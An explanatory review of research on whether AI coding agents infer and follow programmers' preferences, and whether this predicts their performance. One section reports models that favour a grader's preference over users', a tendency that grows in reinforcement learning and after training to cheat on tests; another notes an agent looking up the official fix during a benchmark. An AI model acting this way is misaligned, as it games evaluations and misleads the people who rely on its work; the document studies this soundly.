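An agent working in an existing project has far more evidence of a team's preferences than a single edit provides, because it can read the rest of the team's code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with this evidence in 5,625 trials, using two Claude models in Claude Code and two OpenAI models in Codex.

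In the main experiments, each agent added a function to a small web service for managing tasks and projects. The researchers studied six choices, each between two options that pass the same hidden tests. For example, the new function could return a task's identifier as a number or as text, and look up a label in a dictionary or through a chain of `if` statements.

With no relevant code to copy, the agents showed the same default preferences in 359 of 360 trials. For instance, they returned identifiers as numbers and used the dictionary. When all six existing files did the opposite, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 trials. A consistent habit in an empty project is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will write in a project with its own conventions.

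The researchers also mixed the two styles in each pair. They called one style the alternative, and in five of the six pairs it was the one agents avoided by default. The new function dealt with tasks, and the table shows how often agents used the alternative when it appeared only in the three files about tasks or only in the three files about projects.

| Files using the alternative | In the task files | In the project files |
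|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

The prompt told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so they were partly just following instructions. But it didn't specify which files set the convention, and the agents almost always followed the task files. In every trial the researchers checked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the project files in view, and it often discussed the conflict between the two sets of files before following the task files.

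Agents also followed nearby code in four open-source projects, but one published figure overstates how strongly. When choosing whether to wrap a response in an outer layer, agents matched the local pattern in 355 of 417 working solutions, or 85%. In 207 of those 355, the local pattern was to leave the response unwrapped, which agents do by default. When the local pattern was to wrap the response, agents did so in 148 of 210 cases, or 70%, and in one project Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrapped it.

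An agent that follows local code patterns can appear to model a team's preferences even if it doesn't. Existing code is evidence of what the team wants, so an agent that copies it will often please the reviewer. But pretraining teaches models to continue the patterns in their context, which doesn't require representing anyone's wishes.

One result suggests that the agents were following the closest example more than inferring the team's overall taste. In trials with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, two of the three task files always used text identifiers, and the researchers varied only which two, so the amount of evidence about the team's taste stayed the same. The agent used text identifiers in none of 15 trials when the files for creating and updating tasks used them, and in all 15 when the files for updating and listing tasks did. Following the listing file may have been sensible, since it is the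 only one of the three that retrieves tasks, as the new function does.

A better test would use a codebase that conflicts with the reviewer's preferences. Suppose a former contractor filled the shop's codebase with guarded functions, and the reviewer has spent the past month asking people to remove such checks. An agent that copies nearby code will write another guarded function, while one that models her preferences from her review comments will write the compact version. Researchers could keep the codebase fixed and change only her review comments, so that any change in the agent's code would have to come from her opinions.

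Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested a simpler conflict, in which the prompt contained a written rule or a code example that contradicted every existing file. The written rule named the preferred option and said it took priority over the existing code.

| Guidance in the prompt | Working code in the preferred style |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 38 of 60 |
| Written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Rule and example | 60 of 60 |

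The example failed in all 15 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on text identifiers. The agent may have treated it as just one of several patterns. A written rule removes that ambiguity, but it also removes the need to infer anything, so the 59 successes show that agents can follow instructions, even ones that conflict with both their own defaults and the surrounding code. If the shop's reviewer puts her preferences in a file that the agent loads, she will probably get compact functions, whether or not the agent could have inferred that she likes them.

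### Whose preference the code follows

A model might write code based on what its user wants, or based on what it predicts will earn a high score. In reinforcement learning, that score comes from a grader, an automated process that evaluates the model's output. If the grader gives high scores to the same code the user wants, the code can't show whether the model was following the user's preferences or the predicted score.

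Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, separated the two by inventing a disagreement. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned models on thousands of made-up documents, such as news articles and style guides, which described what different parties prefer. The preferences concerned three matters of coding style:

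- building a list in a single expression (a comprehension) or with a loop
- using single or double quotation marks
- handling errors defensively or letting the program fail immediately

For each style, they trained two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops. The other copy's documents reverse this. Both copies then write code for ordinary tasks, with no mention of the preferences in the prompt, and the researchers compare how often they use comprehensions:

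gap = rate when the grader likes comprehensions − rate when users like comprehensions

A model that writes comprehensions 80% of the time regardless of what it believes has a gap of zero, so its habit cancels out. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the users' preference.

Teaching the model only one party's preference didn't show whom it was trying to please. A model that writes more comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them may have concluded that users like them too. This happened with a model the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When its documents said that EU law favoured comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

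To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For example, when the grader and users had opposite preferences about comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader's preference by 81 percentage points.

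The method did worse on the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on average in the other three sets of tasks. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. It had still moved towards users compared with the original, so the method may be better at detecting changes in a model than at establishing which party it favours overall.

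They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

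These results suggest that a model could know what its user prefers and still write something else because it expects a grader to reward that instead. More information about the user wouldn't fix this. But the models didn't always recall both preferences. In one published transcript, a late version of o3 recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks and used them, but didn't recall that OpenAI's leadership liked double ones. Uneven recall could explain some of the models' apparent tendency to favor graders, although the researchers balanced the documents and checked several other explanations for why that tendency grew during training.

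The experiments also do not show whether models represent what programmers really like, because the researchers invented the preferences and taught them to the models. The experiments do offer a way to change what a model has learned about a person's taste while keeping the task the same. Researchers could use it to teach a model opposite facts about the shop's reviewer and see whether its order functions change to match.

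### Choosing what to improve

In the tests so far, someone other than the model decided what the code should do or which part needed work. Maintainers also want help finding the parts of a codebase that need restructuring. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using refactorings, which improve the structure of code without changing what it does.

This test uses 100 large refactorings by human developers, drawn from 87 GitHub projects and filtered by keywords, size and a language model's ratings. They are far larger than the edits in other tests, touching about 92 files and 2,600 lines on average.

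The benchmark checks an agent's code with rules that search for patterns, because comparing it line by line with the human version would penalise harmless differences. Suppose the shop's developers replaced the checks in every function with a single validator that runs when an order arrives. One rule could look for the old checks, which should disappear, and another for calls to the validator, which should appear. A coding agent wrote an average of 81 such rules for each refactoring. The researchers kept only rules that fitted the code before and after the human change, and used a language model to remove those that enforced arbitrary choices, such as the exact name of a class.

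The alignment score combines the rules with the project's own tests:

alignment = share of rules satisfied, if the tests show no major regression; otherwise 0

An agent that satisfies 60 of 80 rules scores 75% if the tests still pass and 0 if it breaks the project. An agent that changes nothing also scores 0, because it has removed none of the old patterns and added none of the new ones.

The table shows the average scores for GPT-5.2, which did best of the five models. The detailed descriptions averaged about 1,900 characters, and the focus areas averaged 38.

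| What the agent worked from | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Detailed description of the refactoring | 69.6% |
| Focus area only | 7.9% |
| Focus area, after writing its own plan | 15.1% |
| Focus area, with the closest of several plans | 20.6% |

For the last row, another model that had read the full description picked the plan closest to the human refactoring. The gain over a single plan suggests that GPT-5.2 sometimes produced a plan closer to what the developers did, but the benchmark doesn't test whether GPT-5.2 would have picked that plan itself. Letting it choose among its own plans without seeing the answer would test this, and would show how much of the gap comes from poor choices and how much from never proposing the right change.

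Some failures were plainly bad work. Agents fixed a typo in a class name and ignored the broader problem, or added a workaround to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. But much of the drop from 69.6% to 7.9% could be because 38 characters don't determine what the developers did. If there were ten equally good ways to refactor an area, with no rules in common, and developers were equally likely to choose any of them, a second developer with excellent taste would match the first only 10% of the time.

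Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't capture every valid refactoring and that they can't predict a realistic upper limit for it. Giving the same short descriptions to experienced developers from each project would provide that limit. Until someone does that, the 69.6% is good evidence that an agent can carry out a stated preference, but the 7.9% is much weaker evidence that it has bad taste.

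### Choosing where to work

Mathematicians who write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, also have to choose what to do next. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the history of nine Lean projects, which contained more than 6,000 commits. They gave three agents the state of the project before each commit, asked them to "take the next step", and compared the results with what the humans had done.

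The agents strongly favored gaps that someone had marked. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that lets an unfinished proof compile and marks the gap, much like a "to do" comment. The table shows how often changes to existing definitions (the named pieces of a Lean project) were made to ones that contained `sorry`.

| Who made the changes | Share with a marked gap | Median size of a change |
|---|---|---|
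| Humans | 19% | 20 characters |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 103 characters |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 84 characters |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 150 characters |

Humans also deleted 4,913 definitions, while no agent deleted more than 618. Humans tended to change several connected definitions at once, but most of the agents' changes were isolated. The humans were revising the argument as they went, whereas the agents mostly treated its structure as fixed and filled in the missing parts.

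Filling the holes isn't always helpful. Mathematicians sometimes leave a hole because they expect to change the statement or are waiting for a result from elsewhere. Humans later rewrote the statements of between 25% and 48% of the marked definitions that agents chose to work on, so a lot of the agents' work was probably premature.

The study measures the choice of where to act, and its prompt leaves that choice almost completely open. A marked gap is the only explicit sign of unfinished work in the files, so filling it is a reasonable reading of "take the next step". The mathematicians also knew about plans and conversations that the files don't record. A mathematician may leave a gap because she doesn't yet know how to fill it, so the differences that Gyevnár and DeDeo describe as preferences may have other causes. Telling the agents why each gap was there, and checking whether they then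 left the right ones alone, would help separate missing information from a real difference in preference.

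## Whether understanding preferences predicts how well coding agents perform

Asking a model to choose between two functions costs little, while running it as an agent on hundreds of tasks and having people review its work is slow and expensive. If results on the first test predicted results on the second, researchers could save a lot of effort. Whether they do depends on what counts as good performance and how people want to use the prediction.

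### Two outcomes and three kinds of prediction

An agent can do well by passing hidden tests, which it can't see while it works, or by writing changes that a person accepts. Neither outcome guarantees the other. The guarded order function passes its tests, but the shop's reviewer rejects it. Suppose the shop had asked for a check on missing prices, and a hidden test required the exact error message "item has no price". A function that gave the message "price missing" would fail the test, although the reviewer would accept it.

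A preference score could predict either outcome in three ways:

- Across models: models with higher preference scores make better agents.
- Across tasks: an agent does better on the tasks where its model predicts the reviewer's choices correctly.
- By intervention: when researchers improve a model's ability to predict preferences and change nothing else, it becomes a better agent.

Understanding preferences can predict which models code better without predicting which tasks a given model does well on, and improving that understanding may not improve the model's code. Suppose three models predict reviewers' choices 55%, 65% and 75% of the time, and maintainers merge 20%, 35% and 50% of their patches. The correlation across models is perfect, but both scores might rise because the models get larger. A model's patches may then be merged no more often on tasks where it predicted the reviewer's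 choice correctly, and training the smallest model to predict those choices may not get more of its patches merged. The correlation across models is enough for a company choosing between them, but a developer deciding whether to train on preference pairs needs to know whether that training improves the model's patches.

A brief search found no study that correlates preference classification, or a probe for preference, with agents' results. In the nearest evidence, Mittal and colleagues found only a weak link between judges' scores on other tests and their ability to predict developers' choices. If scores on one test of judging don't predict scores on another well, it would be rash to assume that they predict how well a model writes code. The rest of the evidence is indirect and concerns how the two outcomes relate to each other and what else predicts them.

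### What maintainers think of code that passes the tests

METR's study of maintainers is the most direct comparison of test success with human acceptance. It used patches that five models had written for 95 issues in the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR counted the failed patches that maintainers didn't review as rejected.

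METR adjusts for strict reviewing by dividing each agent's merge rate by 68%, the share of 47 already merged human patches that the maintainers accepted. A merge rate of 34% therefore becomes 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The average agent passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, so the unadjusted gap means the maintainers would have merged its patches for only about 21%.

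The adjusted gap could be somewhat too large, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and approved them more readily. But METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the agents' patches to pass review. The gap is too big to result from a strict accept-or-reject decision. When METR counted every patch that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

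Comparisons between models matter more for prediction. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and GPT-5 on 61, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only 63, and most of its improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. So the test scores didn't reflect differences between agents that maintainers noticed. A good preference score might have detected them, but nobody has checked.

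METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence. When the comparison included only models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. The human changes for those tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. A 17-line change gives an agent few chances to do something a reviewer would object to, so the gap might well be wider for the longer changes that people now ask agents to make.

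The results of *SWE-Together* (2026) are more reassuring, because models that solved more tasks needed less correction from users. The study ran seven models twice on each of 109 interactive tasks, and the correlation between the amount of correction and the share of tasks solved was −0.92. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.54 to −0.99. Some correlation is also almost guaranteed, because users have to correct an agent that hasn't solved the task, whatever they think of its style.

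The two studies are compatible. Across models that range from weak to strong, test success and human acceptance will probably rise together. But the gap between them can still be large, and two models with equal test scores can differ in how well people receive their code.

### Problems with the tests

Hidden tests are a flawed measure even of correctness. In 2026, OpenAI audited two of the main benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they can reject other valid solutions. Open-source issues also come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description an agent receives may omit some of what the tests require.

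Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the other audit examined the 138 of 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They looked at failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one issue. But OpenAI chose problems that models tend to fail, where faulty tests are most likely, and METR's sample was small and came from three projects.

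These flaws could hide a real link between understanding preferences and performing well. An overly strict test can reject a patch that is exactly what the maintainers would want. Tests can also pass an agent that has memorized the original fix without inferring anything about the maintainers. Its patch might even be accepted, but memorizing that fix wouldn't help it with a new issue.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what developers ask for. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) classifies the messages in 4,782 agent sessions from users of JetBrains' code editors. Bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but well under half of the messages in sessions with three or more messages. In the other messages, developers ask for explanations, plans, reviews and refactoring, where taste may matter more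 and tests are harder to write.

Slinko and colleagues also split the benchmark's issues into several messages, so that agents received the requirements gradually. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but had no consistent effect on how many issues they solved. A user would notice the extra cost, which the test score doesn't include.

### Which scores match people's votes

In *SWE-IF* (first titled *Vibe Checker*), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether functional correctness alone explains which models people prefer for coding. They suspected that these preferences also depend on how well models follow instructions about style.

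They wrote 30 such instructions that a program can check, mostly based on a Python linter's rules. One sets a maximum line length, and another limits the number of branches in a function. They discarded instructions that a mid-range model already followed more than 90% of the time without any loss of correctness. They then added instructions to two sets of problems, BigCodeBench for practical tasks and LiveCodeBench for programming contests, and ran 31 models on them.

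Each model received a score for functional correctness, which is the share of the original problems it solved on its first attempt. Its score for instruction following is the share of instructions it obeyed when the prompt contained one. The researchers combined the two:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × functional correctness

Finally, they compared the combined score with the models' ratings on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), which has collected over 800,000 votes on coding questions.

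A weighted mix of the instruction-following and functional-correctness scores matched the ratings best on both practical tasks and contest problems. For practical tasks, the best weight on instruction following was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, and 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. On these tasks, instruction following alone had a Spearman correlation more than 0.1 higher than functional correctness alone. Functional correctness was clearly the better single predictor on contest problems. Zhong and colleagues plot the correlations as curves without listing their values, so it is hard to say precisely how much better the mix did.

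Part of that advantage is automatic. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives the two single scores, so the best mixture can't do worse than either on the same data. Choosing α on half of the models and testing it on the other half would give a fairer estimate. The weights also depend on how widely each score varies between models, so a weight of 0.4 doesn't mean that instruction following explains 40% of people's preferences.

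Still, it's plausible that people care about more than whether code works, and the result fits METR's. The result tells us less about whether models understand preferences, because the instructions state the preference outright. A model can follow all of them without being able to guess what anyone wants. Voters also judged chat replies, while an agent's patch has to fit into a codebase they never saw.

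### How general ability can create a correlation

Models that do better on one task tend to do better on almost all others. The published tables for *SWE-IF* list scores for both functional correctness and instruction following on contest problems for 24 models, and the correlation calculated from these scores is about 0.62. Following an instruction such as keeping lines short has little to do with solving contest problems, so a shared general ability probably explains much of the correlation.

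The same thing could produce a strong but uninformative correlation between preference scores and agent scores. Suppose that researchers measure three things for many models: preference classification P, agent performance A, and general ability G. They find these correlations:

- P and A: 0.8
- P and G: 0.9
- A and G: 0.85

A correlation of 0.8 between preference and performance looks impressive. To see how much of it remains among models of equal ability, the researchers can calculate the partial correlation:

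r(P, A with G held fixed) = (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.85²))

The top is 0.8 − 0.765 = 0.035, and the bottom is √(0.19 × 0.2775) = 0.23. The result is about 0.15.

In this example, the models' general ability predicts agent performance better than the preference score does, and the preference score adds little once ability is known. Ability alone accounts for 72.3% of the variation in agent performance (0.85²), and adding the preference score raises this to 72.9%.

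The numbers are invented, and small changes to them can change the result a lot. If ability had a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other scores, the partial correlation would be (0.8 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.44, and the preference score would be well worth having. Most studies have too few models to tell these cases apart. With 31 models, the 95% range around a partial correlation of 0.15 runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. Researchers would need over 300 models to reliably detect a correlation that small.

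Controlling for general ability can also remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. If the ability measure includes tasks that require working out what a person wants, it partly measures understanding of preferences. A low partial correlation would then understate how much that understanding contributes to performance.

### Predicting success from one task to the next

Studies of a single agent avoid this problem because the model's ability stays the same across tasks. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) uses linear probes to predict whether an agent's code passes its tests. The study concerns correctness rather than preference, but it is the closest anyone has come to connecting an agent's hidden states with its results on real codebases.

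The researchers ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, as agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent attempts each task up to ten times, which gives 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps.
2. After every edit, the researchers save the program and run the benchmark's tests on it. The result labels every step until the next edit.
3. They record the hidden states at five layers for every fifth token that the agent writes.
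4. They train a probe on some tasks to predict the labels, and test it on others.

The probes predicted whether the current program passes all its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. They worked best in the middle layers and better for Qwen than for Laguna. A probe trained on one benchmark did clearly better than chance on the other.

Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests some number of steps later. For Laguna, the AUC fell as the probes looked further ahead:

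| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They call this reach the agent's "latent programming horizon" and estimate it at roughly 25 steps, because the AUC falls quickly up to that point and then levels off slightly above chance.

The probe's ability to predict results 25 steps ahead has simpler explanations than the agent planning its code that far in advance. The median run contains only two edits, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later. The probe may also be detecting task difficulty, as Di Cicco's might, and difficulty would predict the result at any distance. This might be why the AUC stays above 0.5 even 50 steps ahead.

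The AUC for the current program could also be too high. Every run starts with code that fails some of the tests. Suppose half the failing steps come before the agent's first edit. A probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would rank those steps below every passing step and tie on the rest. Its AUC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though it detected nothing about the code itself. Silva and colleagues checked that probes trained on shuffled labels score 0.5, but shuffling also breaks the link between editing and passing, so the check can't rule out that the probe relies on it. A classifier given only the step number and the number of edits so far would be a better baseline.

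Like any measure of correctness, this probe couldn't predict which working patches the shop's reviewer would like, but it might save her time by flagging patches that are likely to fail. Silva and colleagues also note that they haven't shown the agent uses the information the probe detects.

Failures on individual tasks often seem to come from misunderstanding the code. *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) analysed the runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified and counted how often agents used tools to read or analyse code. Agents failed more often on tasks where they had to read more. The correlation between this count and success was −0.200, compared with −0.159 for the number of lines agents edited.

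Both correlations are weak, since a correlation of −0.2 explains only about 4% of the variation in success. Harder tasks require more reading, so the count may only reflect difficulty. The researchers therefore built a task where they could control how much code an agent had to understand. The agent received two classes and had to move their shared logic into a common parent while preserving the differences. As the classes grew, agents' accuracy fell, although their edits stayed small. An agent that fails this way has misread what the code does, so knowing more about its reviewer's taste would not help it.

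### What happens when researchers intervene

Nobody seems to have improved a model's ability to predict code preferences and then measured whether it became a better coding agent, though a few experiments change something related.

When Zhong and colleagues added five style instructions to the prompts for practical tasks, o4-mini solved 9.6% fewer problems, while Claude 4 Opus solved slightly more. Across all 31 models, the average score fell on both sets of problems. Trying to satisfy a stated preference can therefore make code less correct, and an agent whose code people accept more often might do worse on tests.

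This trade-off isn't inevitable. When Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a small model to make smaller repairs, as described earlier, its score on a general coding test hardly changed. The training improved something reviewers care about that a test score would have missed. But it changed the model's behavior directly, so it can't show what a better understanding of reviewers would do.

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, an early research update, reports the closest experiment on hidden states. The researchers built a steering vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts, which said either that a script would verify the answer or that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the human grader made the model's answers warmer and changed its behaviour on several safety tests. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, steering in either direction did not significantly change the pass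 rate.

With 100 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points. In some attempts, the agent also looked up the official fix in the project's history. The bigger limitation is that an agent expecting a human reader might write code that reviewers like more, and the hidden tests wouldn't measure that improvement.

It also isn't clear what the vector represents. A commenter on the post separated who the grader is from what the grader rewards, and found that the vector was about equally related to both. It therefore mixes "a human will read this" with "overall quality matters more than matching the right answer".

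### Choosing between two patches

Developers can also use preference classification directly, by having an agent write two patches and a judge pick one. The model that writes the code doesn't need to understand preferences for this to work.

Suppose that each patch is acceptable with probability q, independently of the other, and that the judge picks the acceptable patch with probability p when exactly one of them is acceptable. There are three cases:

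- Both patches are acceptable, with probability q². Any choice succeeds.
- Exactly one is acceptable, with probability 2q(1 − q). The judge succeeds with probability p.
- Neither is acceptable, with probability (1 − q)². Any choice fails.

The probability of ending up with an acceptable patch is therefore:

q² + 2q(1 − q)p

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.6, this is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. Choosing at random would succeed 50% of the time, so the judge adds 5 percentage points but requires a second patch. The table shows other cases.

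| Chance that a patch is acceptable | Random choice | Judge at 60% | Judge at 80% | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11.8% | 15.4% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 91.8% | 95.4% | 99% |

A judge that chooses between two patches helps most when about half of all patches are acceptable, because that is when a pair most often has one acceptable patch and one unacceptable one. Even a perfect judge can't help when both are bad. *CodeTaste* reports a similar limit: GPT-5.2's results were still far from what the developers had done, even when the best of several plans was picked with knowledge of the answer.

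Real gains would probably be smaller than the table suggests. Two attempts by the same agent tend to succeed or fail together. If exactly one patch is acceptable on 20% of tasks instead of 50%, a judge with 60% accuracy adds only 2 points. The value of p may also be lower than the judge's score on preference pairs, because agents' patches are longer than most code in those pairs and depend on files that the judge may not see. If the judge favors defensive checks and the reviewer dislikes them, p could fall below 50%, which is worse than choosing at random.

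### The case for preference classification as a cheap proxy

The main advantage of using preference tests to predict how well coding agents perform is that they cost less than evaluating the agents directly. Testing a judge on 500 preference pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, takes 1,000 short prompts, and researchers can reuse the same labels for every new model. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel spent about $25,000 on the final runs for their study. METR had to recruit and pay maintainers to read each patch, and would have to do so again for the next generation of agents.

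Preference pairs can also measure aspects of code quality that tests miss. METR's maintainers saw differences in quality between agents with nearly equal test scores, and in *SWE-IF* a measure of style improved the match with people's votes. No test yet measures whether code is pleasant to maintain, so people's choices are the only direct evidence of it. A team could also build pairs from its own reviews to check whether a model can predict that team's preferences, which public benchmarks can't measure.

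A preference score can be useful even if it predicts performance imperfectly. A developer with forty versions of a model could use preference pairs to discard the lowest-scoring thirty and run only the other ten as agents. The score might mainly reflect general ability, which wouldn't matter for discarding weak models but would matter when the developer compared the last few versions.

The score could also help explain why an agent fails. Suppose maintainers keep rejecting an agent's patches as too long. If the agent's model reliably picks the compact version in comparisons, the developer should change how the agent writes code, perhaps by adding a line to the prompt. If the model picks the longer, guarded version, the developer should give it better information about what maintainers want. The developer couldn't distinguish these problems from the merge rate alone.

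### The case against it

Agents have to write code, which is a different skill from choosing between versions of it. An agent has to find the right file, understand what it does, and produce a working change before the shop's reviewer sees anything. Many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected had problems with functionality, and a model that knew the maintainers' preferences perfectly could have made the same mistakes. An agent that knows nothing about the reviewer's preferences can also do well by following a written rule. A preference score may therefore not predict whether an agent succeeds.

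Benchmarks that developers already run may also predict agent performance as well as preference pairs do, or better. If general ability explains most of the correlation, developers can use any of those benchmarks instead. Preference pairs are useful for this purpose only if they add information beyond the benchmark scores, and no published study has shown that they do.

The most serious problem is that a judge's accuracy can depend on which agent wrote the code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge the patches of 35 coding agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, then compared their verdicts with the test results. The judges wrongly accepted more failed patches from stronger agents, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the rank correlation between an agent's capability and the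 rate of wrong acceptance averaged 0.94.

An error of this kind can make a new agent appear better than an old one when it isn't. Suppose half of the old agent's patches are good, and the judge accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It then accepts 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% overall. Half of the new agent's patches are also good, but its bad patches look more convincing, so the judge accepts 40% of them. The overall acceptance rate rises to 60%, although the share of good patches is the same. Retesting the judge on the old preference pairs wouldn't reveal the error, because its accuracy on those pairs hasn't changed.

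This happened in practice with agents of similar quality. The judges ranked the 35 agents much as the tests did, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. But in 8 of 60 comparisons between successive versions, a judge's scores indicated an improvement that the test results couldn't establish. Correcting the judges' scores with error rates measured on the older version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

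Li's study concerns correctness, and it relies on test results with the flaws that OpenAI described. If strict tests reject some valid patches, and stronger agents write more of these patches, then some of the acceptances counted as errors were correct. Human review of the patches is pending. But the same problem could easily arise with taste. A judge that has learned to associate short functions with careful programmers may do well on pairs from older agents, then fail on a newer agent that writes short but unreadable functions.

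Training an agent to maximise the judge's score makes this more likely, because it rewards whatever the judge overrates. A proxy is safest when nobody optimises for it, but that is hard to ensure when the score's main advantage is that developers can compute it easily and often.
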